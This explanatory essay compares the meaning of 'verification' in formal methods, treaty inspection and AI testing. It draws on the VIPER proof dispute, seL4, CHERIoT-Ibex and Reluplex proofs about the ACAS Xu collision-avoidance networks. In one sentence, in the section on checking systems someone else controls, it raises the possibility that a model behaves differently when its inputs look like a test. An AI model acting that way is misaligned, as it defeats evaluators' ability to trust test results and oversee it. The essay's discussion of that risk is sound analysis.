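# What "verification" means in formal methods, treaties and the testing of AI models

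## What "verification" means to programmers, treaty inspectors and AI testers

Verification means checking a claim about how a system works or how somebody behaves. Software engineers, arms controllers and AI developers might all report that a "system has been verified", but they would mean different things. A programmer trained in mathematical methods would mean there is a proof that a model of the program satisfies a written statement of what the program must do. A treaty inspector would mean that a team had gathered evidence about a country's weapons or factories and judged that the country was keeping its agreement. An AI tester would usually mean that somebody had run the model on a set of test problems, perhaps more than once, and the results had held up.

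The proof, if it is right, covers every input that the written statement allows. The inspector's judgement covers the conduct of a party that had the chance to hide things, and it can be wrong. The test results cover only the inputs that the tester tried, and anything beyond them is inference. The proof is usually called formal verification, and compliance verification is a fair name for the inspector's work. AI developers call their testing evaluation when they are careful about terms.

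### Definitions in the standards

Software engineers often begin with two questions that the American software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1984. Lecture slides from UC Irvine give them as "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. The slides also include Boehm's longer definitions. Verification means determining whether the products of one phase of development fulfil the requirements from the previous phase, and validation means evaluating whether the finished software complies with its requirements. Neither definition covers the possibility that the requirements themselves are wrong, which is the problem behind the validation question.

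IEEE (1990), the professional body of electrical and electronics engineers, listed two senses of "verification" in its glossary of software terms: a phase-by-phase check much like Boehm's, and "formal proof of program correctness". According to another entry in the glossary, such a proof must show that the conditions on the program's output follow logically from the conditions on its input and from its processing steps. "Total correctness" also requires the program to finish on every permitted input. Verification therefore includes both checking a design document against earlier requirements and proving a theorem about the code.

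ISO 9000, the quality management vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines verification more broadly. In the 2005 edition, which Electropedia's *verification* (2015) reproduces, it is "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Validation, which Electropedia's *validation* (2024) takes from the 2015 edition, concerns the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". The IEEE glossary of 1990, however, defines *validation* as evaluating a system to determine whether it satisfies specified requirements, which is nearly ISO's definition of *verification*. An engineer who tests a finished product against its requirements is therefore validating it under the IEEE definition and verifying it under ISO's. ISO's sense of validation is more useful because it leaves a separate word for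 checking whether the requirements were good. ISO's *Quality management* (2026), the current edition of the vocabulary, modifies some definitions again.

In arms control, verification means "gathering and analyzing information to make a judgement about parties' compliance or non-compliance", according to *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC. A panel of government experts used nearly the same words in a 2007 report to the United Nations, adding that parties' obligations can come from Security Council decisions as well as from treaties.

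Treaty verification means judging a party's conduct. Cameras, seismic sensors and on-site inspectors, such as those the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to count nuclear material, only supply the information for that judgement. UNIDIR and VERTIC do not expect certainty. In their view, a system well short of perfect can still deter cheating, because a state that means to cheat can never be sure of escaping notice, and it lets honest parties show that they are honest. The United Nations panel was more pessimistic about certain weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military purposes. It found that attempts to break the rules in these cases "may not be detectable or confirmable as illicit".

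AI developers inherited the engineers' vocabulary, including its confusions. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan by the US standards agency for an AI standard, groups the work under "testing, evaluation, verification and validation", or TEVV. Evaluation is the umbrella term. Verification establishes whether a system meets the specifications its developers worked to, and validation whether it suits the buyer's actual use, which requires knowing something about the buyer. Testing is one of several methods, a repeatable procedure for measuring some characteristic. NIST gives the example of scoring a system on how many inputs from a dataset it answers as expected, which is how most benchmark scores are produced.

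Proof has almost no place in AI testing. In July 2025, NIST wrote that formal verification of large models "is not generally achievable", that many findings will be probabilistic, and that some objectives have no criterion precise enough to check against. It also acknowledged that people use the key terms inconsistently, even within AI. A year later, NIST still had only an outline of the standard. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which NIST published in August 2026, listed how to define the four terms as its first item for comment.

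AI developers mostly use "evaluation" more narrowly than NIST does, to mean running a model on chosen inputs and inferring its abilities or tendencies from the results. This is the usual source of evidence about frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time.

### Specifications, errors, provers and verifiers

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For example, a specification for a digital kitchen scale might require the display to be within 2 g of the true mass for any load up to 5 kg. "Be helpful and do no harm" is not a specification, because two competent people could watch the same behaviour and disagree about whether it complied. Validation means checking whether the specification is worth meeting. A baker who needs 3 g of yeast could ruin the bread using a scale that meets the specification above, because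 the reading could be off by as much as 2 g.

Any check can miss a violation, as when an inspector passes a scale that reads 20 g heavy, or raise a false alarm, as when an inspector condemns an accurate scale because it stood on a sloping counter. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. An inspector who condemned every scale would never miss a violation, but the inspections would be useless.

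Computer scientists often describe a check as an exchange between a prover, who makes a claim and supplies evidence for it, and a verifier, who checks the evidence. Suppose the prover claims that 8,633 is not prime and supplies the factors 89 and 97. The verifier multiplies them and gets 8,633, which confirms the claim. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know how the prover found the factors, because no such pair exists for a prime number. A checking method that never accepts a false claim is called sound.

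Many sound methods accept a tiny error probability that the verifier knows in advance. For example, a man who cannot tell red from green holds two balls that are identical except possibly in colour, and a friend insists that their colours differ. The man puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks the friend whether he swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess. The probability of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million, and the man can do another ten rounds if he finds that too high.

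Treaty inspections are not sound in this sense. Their designers can sometimes calculate a detection probability, the chance that the inspection finds a violation of a given size, but it may be far below 100%.

### Checking a system that somebody else controls

In *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, the political scientist Robert Trager (2025) distinguishes two kinds of verification, in a way similar to the distinction between engineers and arms controllers. In the first, computer scientists examine a system they control, including its past activity, to find out whether they built it correctly. In the second, someone else controls the system and may be trying to signal to the verifier that it has the right properties. Trager argues that the second kind has all the technical problems of the first, plus new ones.

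The main new problem is an adversary, who can learn how the check works and plan around it, whereas a bug in your own program does not move when you look for it. Suppose a trader has 20 market stalls with one scale each, and two of the scales are rigged. An inspector picks five scales at random and tests them. The inspector misses both rigged scales with probability 15/20 × 14/19, about 55%, so the detection probability is about 45%. If the inspector's list leaks the night before, the trader puts the rigged scales on other stalls and the detection probability drops to zero, even though the inspector makes the same five measurements with the same weights and equal care.

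Control over the evidence causes a second problem. An honest trader and a crooked one will both declare that their scales are accurate, so the declaration is worth very little. Evidence helps only to the extent that a cheat would find it hard to produce. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that a state in breach may even use inspections to claim a "clean bill of health", in which case a weak check is worse than none. Honest parties also have reasons to keep inspectors out of some rooms. The United Nations panel cites national security and commercial secrets, and wants these balanced against the needs of verification, a trade-off that an engineer debugging her own code doesn't face.

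Trager has another argument for why AI governance needs this harder kind of checking. Competing developers trade safety against performance; a developer that spends longer on testing, for instance, gets to market later. If a researcher finds a technique that makes systems safer at every level of performance, the developers' systems may not end up much safer, because each developer can use the gain to increase performance and cut safety elsewhere. A developer would have less reason to do this if it could be sure its rivals were holding back, which requires checking systems that the rivals control. Trager made this argument in a short talk with a diagram but no data, so he showed how the safety gain could be lost, but not how much of it would be. He wants both kinds of verification. For domestic systems, he suggests that companies supplying compute, the computing power used to train and run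 AI models, could act as intermediaries for regulators, much as banks do in finance.

The distinction is less sharp for AI than for ordinary software, because it assumes that a system in your possession cannot change its behavior when it is being tested. That assumption is safe for a kitchen scale but less safe for a model that may behave differently when its inputs look like a test.

### Five questions and a kitchen scale

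Calling something "verification" leaves much unspecified, so it helps to ask the same five questions each time: what is claimed, about which object, on what assumptions, against what adversary, and with what chance of error? A kitchen scale is simple enough that we can answer all five in full, and three people can verify it in three different ways.

The owner puts a 500 g weight on the scale, reads 500, and goes back to cooking. The trading inspector meets the same model of scale on the 20 market stalls, arrives unannounced, brings weights of her own and tests five scales at random. The third person, a programmer, never touches a scale at all and studies the software. The program takes the current sensor reading, subtracts the reading for the empty pan, divides by the number of sensor counts per gram, and rounds to the nearest gram. If each reading can take 65,536 values, there are about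 4.3 billion pairs of readings, and nobody is going to try them all with weights. The proof takes one line. Rounding to the nearest whole number never moves a figure by more than a half, so for every pair the display lies within half a gram of the exact result. (A fuller proof would also have to rule out overflow, where a number grows too large for the memory set aside for it.)

| | Owner | Trading inspector | Proof about the software |
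|---|---|---|---|
| What is claimed? | The scale reads correctly | The trader gives customers fair weight, within a legal tolerance | The display is within half a gram of the exact result, for every pair of readings |
| Of which object? | This scale, at 500 g, today | The scales on the stalls, and the trader's conduct | A mathematical model of the program |
| On what assumptions? | The weight really is 500 g, and other loads behave alike | The inspector's weights are good, and the trader can neither foresee the sample nor swap scales afterwards | The model matches the code inside the scale, and the sensor and calibration are right |
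| Against what adversary? | None | A trader who profits from every missing gram | A dishonest author of the proof, whom anyone can catch by rechecking it; nobody who tampers with the scale |
| With what chance of error? | Unknown at other loads | About 55% for missing two rigged scales among 20 | None inside the model; no known figure for a mismatch between model and scale |

The proof makes much the strongest claim in the table, but what it covers is the furthest removed from the physical scale. If a trader fixes a magnet under the pan, the proved software will still round the false reading correctly to the nearest gram. The inspector has a fair chance of finding the magnet but almost no chance of finding a bug that appears at one pair of readings in 4.3 billion, which the proof rules out. The dispute over VIPER, a microprocessor sold as proved, also concerned how far a proof reached towards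 the physical object.

Traders can also exploit the legal tolerance. If it is 5 g, a trader who knows the figure can set every scale to read 4 g heavy and pass every inspection. Tightening the tolerance to 1 g would stop that, but it would also fail slightly worn scales that nobody has tampered with. The owner of a kitchen scale never faces this choice, because nobody has set the scale to read just inside the limit.

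## The VIPER microprocessor and the dispute over a chip sold as proved

VIPER was a 32-bit microprocessor for systems in which a computer fault could kill people, such as aircraft and nuclear power plants. W. J. Cullyer, Clive Pygott and John Kershaw designed it in the 1980s at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence. They kept it simple, with few instructions and no interrupts (signals that make a processor pause one task to handle another). The chip also halted when it detected an error, for example when a sum overflowed or the memory took too long to respond.

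The designers intended from the start to prove VIPER correct, and its sellers soon announced a proof. The computer scientist Avra Cohn collected some of the claims in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989). In December 1987 Charter Technologies, a company that sold development tools for VIPER, advertised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". The registration form for a VIPER symposium at RSRE carried the same claim. In 1988 an engineer at another firm wrote that "the gate-level logic design has been proven to conform" to the specification. By then VIPER was coming into use in systems for releasing weapons from aircraft.

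Cohn had done the main proofs, at the University of Cambridge, and she knew they didn't support the advertised claim. Several necessary proofs were missing, though more work could have supplied them. But even a complete set would have been about descriptions of VIPER, and no further work could have made it a proof about the chip itself.

### Four descriptions of one processor

The designers described VIPER at four levels, each more detailed than the last. The top level was a mathematical function called NEXT. It takes the machine's state as a programmer sees it (the memory, three registers, the program counter, a one-bit flag and a "stopped" flag) and gives the state after one instruction.

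The next description, the major state machine, splits each instruction into phases such as fetching it, doing the arithmetic and reading from memory. The block model divides the processor into connected units, including an instruction decoder and the arithmetic-logic unit (ALU). The designers described these units and their connections partly in formulas and partly in drawings. The most detailed description was the circuit of logic gates, which the manufacturers Marconi and Plessey worked out from the block model in their own design languages.

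To prove that the gates conform to NEXT, somebody has to prove the connection between each pair of adjacent levels. If any of these proofs is missing, the gates have not been proved to conform.

| Connection | Who worked on it, and how | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Top level and major state machine | Cullyer by hand, then Cohn with a theorem prover | Cohn found errors, corrected them and finished the proof |
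| Top level and block model | Cohn with a theorem prover | Unfinished |
| Block model and gates | Pygott and colleagues, by simulation | Errors found and fixed, but no proof |
| Gates and physical chip | Tests on manufactured chips | No proof possible |

Cohn used HOL, a program in which the user guides a proof and the computer checks each step. Her first proof connected the top level to the major state machine. It took six months and more than a million elementary steps, according to *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, a review for NASA by Brock and Hunt (1991). While working on the proof, she found that the major state machine, which was supposed to check whether the instruction just fetched was legal, checked the previous instruction instead. Cullyer had already "proved" this machine correct by hand. The manufactured chips didn't have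 the fault, because they weren't built from the major state machine.

This was the only connection anyone finished, and it covers little. The same symbol stands for the ALU in both descriptions, so the proof doesn't depend on what the ALU does, just as you can show that (3 + 4) × *k* equals 7 × *k* without knowing *k*. The proof would hold even if the ALU added incorrectly. Cohn wrote that VIPER could not usefully be called verified on this basis.

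The block model does include the arithmetic. Cohn first had to turn its drawings into logic, which took some guesswork, and in her first attempt she swapped the names of two lines. She derived a series of plausible results from the faulty description and noticed the mistake only later, while looking through the description unsystematically. HOL could not have detected the mistake, because each step followed from the description she had given it.

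After the description was corrected, Cohn worked out what the block model leaves in the registers after every type of instruction. She still had to prove that these results match NEXT, but never did because time and money were short, HOL had no ready-made theory of strings of bits, and some cases might have needed the designers' knowledge of the circuit.

Addition shows how small some of the remaining gaps were. NEXT extends two 32-bit numbers to 33 bits, adds them and keeps the lowest 32 bits of the result. The block model adds the 32-bit numbers directly and also keeps the lowest 32 bits. The answers must agree because the low digits of a sum depend only on the low digits of the numbers added. For example, 1,347 + 2,285 and 47 + 85 both end in 32. But this still has to be proved in the logic, and other cases were much less obvious. The design team read through Cohn's results, saw no definite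 errors, and went no further. Cohn (1988), in *Correctness properties of the Viper block model*, described the proof as "partially completed" and warned against careless use of the word "verification".

### Simulation in place of proof

Pygott used a method called intelligent exhaustion to compare the block model with the gates. Both descriptions are simulated on the same inputs and their outputs compared. If they agree on every possible input, they are equivalent, and this is as good as a proof. But the number of possible input patterns can be very large. A 32-input AND gate, which outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, has about 4.3 billion.

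Most of these patterns are redundant, since a single 0 determines the output whatever the other inputs are. The simulator can set one input to 0 and mark the other 31 "unknown", which covers about two billion patterns at once. Thirty-two such runs, one for each input, plus one with every input at 1, cover every pattern.

Adders don't allow such savings, because almost any digit can affect the final carry. Brock and Hunt put the number of patterns needed for the carry of an *n*-bit adder at around 2<sup>*n*+2</sup>, which is 64 for four bits and 17 billion for 32. RSRE therefore cut the ALU into eight four-bit slices and checked those. It relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the claim that the slices and the circuitry joining them make a correct 32-bit ALU.

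RSRE used more than 6,000 patterns in all, but never proved that they covered every case. Kershaw believed the method was sound, although it rejected some good circuits. But it was sound only if the patterns were complete, which a person had to ensure. Kershaw admitted in a foreword to the NASA review that this depended "too much on human assiduity for comfort". RSRE later replaced the method with an automatic tool, which it used in 1989 to recheck a newer version of the chip, except for some comparison circuits that had too many inputs.

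Another problem was that Pygott's simulations and Cohn's proofs used versions of the block model in different languages, and somebody had translated between them by hand. Still, the simulations exposed errors in the early circuits that, in Pygott's view, ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed.

A complete chain would have had another weakness at the top. NEXT cannot represent an operator resetting the chip or the memory failing to respond, so Cohn had to assume that neither happened. No proof covered halting on a memory failure, which was one of the features meant to make VIPER suitable for dangerous work. Brock and Hunt also pointed out that NEXT never mentions negative numbers. A programmer could not have used it to prove even that a program adds two signed integers correctly.

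### What a claim of "verified" has to state

Cohn also had an objection that would apply even to a finished proof. Designers can write down their intention in logic, but nobody can prove that they wrote down what they meant. People can measure the chip itself, but to reason about it they have to describe it first, and any description leaves things out. A proof can show only that two models agree, and the models have what Cohn called "an uncheckable and possibly imperfect relation" to the intention and the device.

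VIPER shows how loosely an abstract design can be related to the actual chips. The manufacturers were already making chips when Cohn began her first proof, and they worked from different documents than she did. People could therefore learn little about the chips from an error found in the major state machine, and little more from a proof that it had none. Cohn guessed that the correctness of an abstract design contributes fairly little to the reliability of real systems, though she stressed that she was no expert on reliability. She thought the design and the chips would be more closely linked if designers, provers and manufacturers all worked from the same formal text.

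In the meantime, she wanted anyone who called a system "verified" to say which features the specification leaves out, how detailed the lowest-level model is, and what the proof assumes about starting conditions and normal operation. Readers should then weigh the proof alongside everything else that has to work, such as the mechanical parts and the operators' training.

An advertisement that met these conditions in 1988 might have said, "We have proved that the phases of each VIPER instruction combine to give the specified result, assuming the arithmetic is right, nobody resets the chip and the memory always responds." The same conditions are a good test for a proof about a neural network, or for the Lean proofs behind a cryptographic system published in 2026.

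Cohn's conditions cover the claim, the object and the assumptions, but not the adversary. In VIPER's case, the sellers had a motive to mislead. Cohn did mention a partial remedy, an agreed standard format for proofs that would let a second laboratory recheck them by machine. Rechecking would expose an incorrect proof, but not a brochure that described a correct proof misleadingly.

### The NASA review and the lawsuit

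NASA commissioned its review from Computational Logic, a Texas company. Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt interviewed the designers and the Cambridge team in April 1989 and concluded that the claims of formal verification were "unfounded". To accept the claims, they would have needed at least a more rigorous check of the gates, a proof for the whole ALU, the rest of Cohn's block-model proof, and a specification that included integers. They accepted that VIPER was verified "in the traditional hardware engineering sense", meaning that engineers had simulated it extensively and checked it informally. VIPER thus met something like the first of IEEE's two definitions of verification, but not the second.

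Hunt was not a neutral judge, since he had verified a processor himself, the FM8501, and the review repeatedly presents its successor as the better approach. But Cohn, who had every reason to want credit for the VIPER proofs, agreed that nobody had proved the gate-level design. Kershaw, the project leader, conceded in the foreword that a claim to have proved a physical device is not justified in strictly mathematical terms. He remained confident that the chip was correct, based on informal argument, simulation and tests. He may well have been right, but a customer who had paid for a proof was not getting one.

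Charter Technologies sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, alleging that it had misrepresented VIPER as proved. Charter's own advertising had also described VIPER as proved. The company went into liquidation before the case reached trial, so no judge ruled on what a buyer can expect from the word "proof".

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw a "fundamental disagreement about the meaning of 'proof'" in the controversy. In *Proof and the computer*, MacKenzie (1996) later distinguished two conceptions of proof: formal proof, which has the authority of logic and requires every step to follow an explicit rule, and rigorous argument, which has the authority of mathematics.

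The titles of RSRE's reports offer some evidence for this reading. Pygott's 1985 report on intelligent exhaustion, a simulation method, has "Formal Proof" in its title. An engineer who regards exhaustive checking as proof could have written the advertisements in good faith. But Cohn reported that VIPER's designers, like the Cambridge group, understood verification to mean a complete formal proof in an explicit logic. The parties probably did disagree about the meaning of "proof", but VIPER did not meet either standard. Even the looser one, a rigorous argument by cases, requires showing that the cases are complete, and RSRE had not shown this for its 6,000 patterns.

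### Proofs that nobody reads

Computer scientists had been arguing for a decade about whether proofs of programs were worth having. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) wrote that mathematicians gain confidence in a theorem gradually, as colleagues read the proof, look for holes, restate it in their own terms and use it in other work. This can take years; Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. They argued that proofs about programs are too long, shallow and dull for anyone to read, so nobody has good reason to believe them.

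They also argued that because people's requirements are informal and programs are formal, some step from one to the other must be informal. Checking a program against a specification is informative only if the two are independent, and in practice programmers adjust each to fit the other. Real software changes constantly, and a proof for one version may not carry over to another that differs by a single line. Finally, they worried about complacency. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, for example, had left out special provisions for handling errors because verified programs should not have any.

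Leslie Lamport, in a later comment on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, called some of De Millo and colleagues' observations excellent but their conclusions wrong. He thought they had offered a false choice between engineering with no verification and an unrealistic kind of verification defended only by naive enthusiasts, though he added that there were unfortunately quite a few of them. *A Polemical Overreach?* (Lipton, 2019) describes a colleague of the editor Harry Lewis still objecting to the paper's place in an anthology of classics, forty years after the paper's publication.

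VIPER gives each side some support. Cullyer's hand proof was readable but wrong, and the error was exposed only by a machine-checked proof with a million steps that nobody would ever read. This is a serious problem for the claim that belief in a proof has to come from its readers. But Cohn's swapped line names were an error in translating the drawing into logic, where De Millo and colleagues said an informal gap must remain, and a person had to notice that error without help from the machine.

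The paper's prediction about automatic verifiers has held up poorly. De Millo and colleagues wrote that a verifier's message for a real program of any complexity "will never read 'VERIFIED'". They assumed that a proof is only as good as its human readers, but the people they were criticising had planned from early on to have computers check the proofs. That requires trusting the checking program, which can have bugs of its own. As the computer scientist John Regehr points out, verification tools are complex software and are not always easy to test. But one checker can check thousands of proofs, so it is worth examining much more carefully than any one of them.

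### Can a theorem be about a machine?

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that attempts to verify programs rested on an equivocation between algorithms and running programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so we can prove things about it. A program running on a computer is part of a physical process, in which it causes voltages to change, and we can only learn how a physical process behaves by observing it. Fetzer therefore concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

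Fetzer's article drew many angry letters. One, from William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, summarized his argument in three steps: the purpose of program verification is to guarantee how programs perform; guarantees are possible for algorithms but not for programs that a machine can execute; and trying to guarantee reliability therefore brings little benefit at great risk. Fetzer accepted the summary, as long as the first step was read as the view of verification's supporters.

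Fetzer's best-known example of someone who held that view was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who wrote in 1969 that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be found from its text by deduction. The mathematician Richard Dudley later noticed that the usual quotation leaves out part of Hoare's phrase "executing it in any given environment". The University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?* quotes Hoare as saying that if the program, compiler and hardware were all proved correct, confidence would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". So Hoare was aware of the physical machine, although "only" suggests that he did not expect much trouble from it.

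Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, accepted Fetzer's distinction but denied that it was a serious objection. Barwise, a logician, gave the name "Fallacy of Identification" to confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models, and thought that both sides of the debate had committed it. But the same gap exists wherever people apply mathematics. An engineer who calculates that a beam will carry five tonnes has proved something about an ideal beam, and the calculation is still useful if the model fits the real beam well enough. Barwise thought that models of computers fit better than most, since people built computers and know how they work.

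He was more worried about whether the algorithm was the right one for the job. A proof of program correctness shows that the program carries out a certain algorithm, but the whole system works only if that algorithm is also suitable. Judging that requires a model of the environment and the users. "Next to modeling this sort of stuff adequately," he wrote, modelling a computer is "a piece of cake". In the standards' terms, this is a problem of validation.

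John McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, made a similar distinction using a program that controls landings at an airport. One kind of specification concerns only the program's inputs, outputs and internal data, such as a rule that the program must not clear an aeroplane to land until it has a report that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program complies is a purely mathematical question. Another kind of specification says that the aeroplanes land safely. This depends on the sensors and radio working, the pilots obeying, and all aircraft in the area using the system. Proving the second specification from the first requires a theory about all these things, and the conclusion is only as good as that theory. McCarthy called the first kind "illocutionary" and the second "perlocutionary", terms from the philosophy of language that distinguish ordering someone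 to do something from getting them to do it.

NEXT is a specification of McCarthy's first kind. "The reactor does not melt down" is one of the second kind, and someone designing a reactor around VIPER would have needed much more than NEXT to establish it. McCarthy (2009), in *What is a proof?*, also accused De Millo and colleagues of confusing the two kinds.

The most recent reply is from Lawrence Paulson, who wrote to the journal with Cohn in 1989 about Fetzer's article. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer's point is valid only against someone who thinks verification would let us give up testing. He prefers Cohn's critique because she concentrated on what people had and had not verified. He also explains why testing can't replace proof. Someone who has driven a car round the block can make a fair guess at how it will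 handle a steep hill, but Paulson compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully yet might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

Paulson is right about what follows from Fetzer's argument, but the person he describes did exist. McCarthy's reply to Fetzer gives the goal of program verification as "to eliminate testing the program on cases". Yet McCarthy also says there that a verified program can still go wrong if the machine breaks, the manual describes the machine incorrectly, the compiler or the proof checker has a bug, or the specification is not what the customer wanted. Several of these problems can be found only by testing. So Fetzer had identified a real confusion, and his objection holds against an advertisement for "a proof that the chip conforms". But he was wrong to infer that there was little to gain from proofs, since even VIPER's incomplete ones had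 turned up errors that Cullyer missed.

### What a finished proof covers

The seL4 kernel is a good example of software with a finished proof. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what every other program can access. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's roughly 9,000 lines of code, written in the programming language C, conform to an abstract specification of what the kernel must do. Later work extended the proof to the compiled machine code on some processors, so users there no longer have to trust the compiler. The proof covers every sequence of calls that the specification allows.

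The proof also assumes that the processor behaves as its manual describes and that certain low-level parts, such as the code that starts the kernel, are correct. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, one of the project's leaders, what the team still tests. Klein's list includes code that the proof assumes is correct, kernel configurations that the proof does not cover, speed and timing, and how the kernel works with other software. The team also tests some of the verified code to confirm that the specification is what people wanted. A reader could work out from this list most of what Cohn wanted people to state when they call something "verified".

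The evidence so far suggests that bugs tend to be in the parts of a system that its proof does not cover. Paulson mentions a study of C compilers that found bugs in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, but only in its unverified parts. He says that bugs do not seem to turn up in verified code. This observation covers only a small number of very carefully built systems, but it is what we would expect if the proofs were preventing bugs.

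seL4's assumption about the processor is the sort of thing VIPER's designers had hoped to prove, and hardware engineers can now do much of this. CHERIoT-Ibex is a Microsoft processor core with built-in protection against common memory errors that attackers exploit. As the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers lead significant advance in processor verification for CHERIoT-Ibex* describes, Tom Melham, the undergraduate Louis-Emile Ploix and Alasdair Armstrong of Cambridge developed a framework for proving that the processor's design behaves identically to a formal specification of its instructions. The proofs are unbounded, meaning that they cover executions of any length. Melham had been in the Cambridge hardware group in VIPER's day, and Cohn thanked him for his comments on her paper.

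The team avoided one of VIPER's weak points by using software to translate the specification into SystemVerilog, a hardware design language. Cohn had to do this sort of work by hand, and she swapped two lines in the process. The proof framework is also in the processor's public code repository, so engineers can rerun the checks on new versions. This partly answers De Millo and colleagues' complaint that real designs keep changing, although a big enough change may still need new human work.

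But the proof covers only the design. Manufacturers have to turn the design into gates and the gates into silicon, and the theorem does not cover a flaw in one wafer, an overheated chip or an attacker who tampers with the power supply. If seL4's processor had a proof like this one, seL4's users would no longer have to assume that its design follows the manual, but they would still have to assume that the factory built the chip correctly.

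Oxford's announcement is worded less carefully than the work it describes. It explains formal verification as ensuring that "a processor behaves exactly as intended under all possible conditions", though Cohn had said that we can't prove anything about a processor or an intention. The more modest claim is that the SystemVerilog design matches the written specification of its instructions for executions of any length. That is still much stronger than anything VIPER's sellers could truthfully have said.

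## Proofs about trained neural networks: the ACAS Xu aircraft system

People wrote the code of seL4 and drew the circuits of VIPER, so a proof could follow the reasons they had for each part. A neural network is a long formula full of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples, so there are no designer's reasons for each number that a proof could follow. But the numbers stay fixed once training stops, which makes the network as definite a mathematical object as a circuit, and people can prove theorems about it. The best-known example involves ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid mid-air collisions.

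ACAS Xu receives measurements of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which means carry on, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong one is 3. The developers first stored the advice in a lookup table, but it needed more than 2 GB of memory, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They then tried neural networks that imitate the table and fit in less than 3 MB.

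There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose their separation in height (nine possibilities). Each network takes five inputs, which are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. It gives each possible piece of advice a score, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 units, arranged in six layers between the inputs and the scores. A unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, and applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

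Engineers had previously tested collision avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Such tests can't rule out faults in a network, because distances, angles and speeds vary continuously and a fault could lie between any two tested points.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a program that either proves a property of such a network or finds an input that violates it. They wrote ten properties for ACAS Xu. The third concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. If

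- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
- the intruder is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of dead ahead,
- its heading differs from the drone's by at least 3.10 radians, so that it is flying almost directly at the drone, and
- the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more,

then "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score. Anyone can check whether a given input and output comply, so this is a specification in the full sense. Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks on which the team tested it.

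| Property, in short | Networks | Result | Computer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
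| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large separation in height: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| 8. Large separation in height, previous advice weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
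| 9. Intruder near, previous advice weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

The two false properties had different consequences. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on 35 of its 36 networks, but the team decided that these networks were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so if that advice was a turn, "clear of conflict" can score badly even when the intruder is far away. The attempt at verification therefore served as validation, because it exposed a poor specification.

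Property 3 is also weaker than it sounds. The aircraft are less than a second apart, closing at more than 1,900 feet per second, and even a strong turn would move the drone sideways by only about 20 feet. The theorem rules out absurd advice but does not show that the aircraft miss each other. A claim that they do would be one of McCarthy's specifications about the world, and proving it would need a theory of how both aircraft fly. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with other work on safe regions for ACAS X, the wider family of systems, to show that following the advice prevents collisions.

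### A two-unit network, by hand

A much smaller network shows how these proofs work. It has two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each between 0 and 1, and its output is

*y* = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) + ReLU(*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>).

Suppose we want to prove that *y* is never more than 1.5. The method that takes the least computation is interval bound propagation, which works out the range of each unit in turn. The difference *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> lies between −1 and 1, so the output of the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The second ReLU has the same range. Adding the two gives *y* ≤ 2, which is true but too weak to prove that *y* ≤ 1.5.

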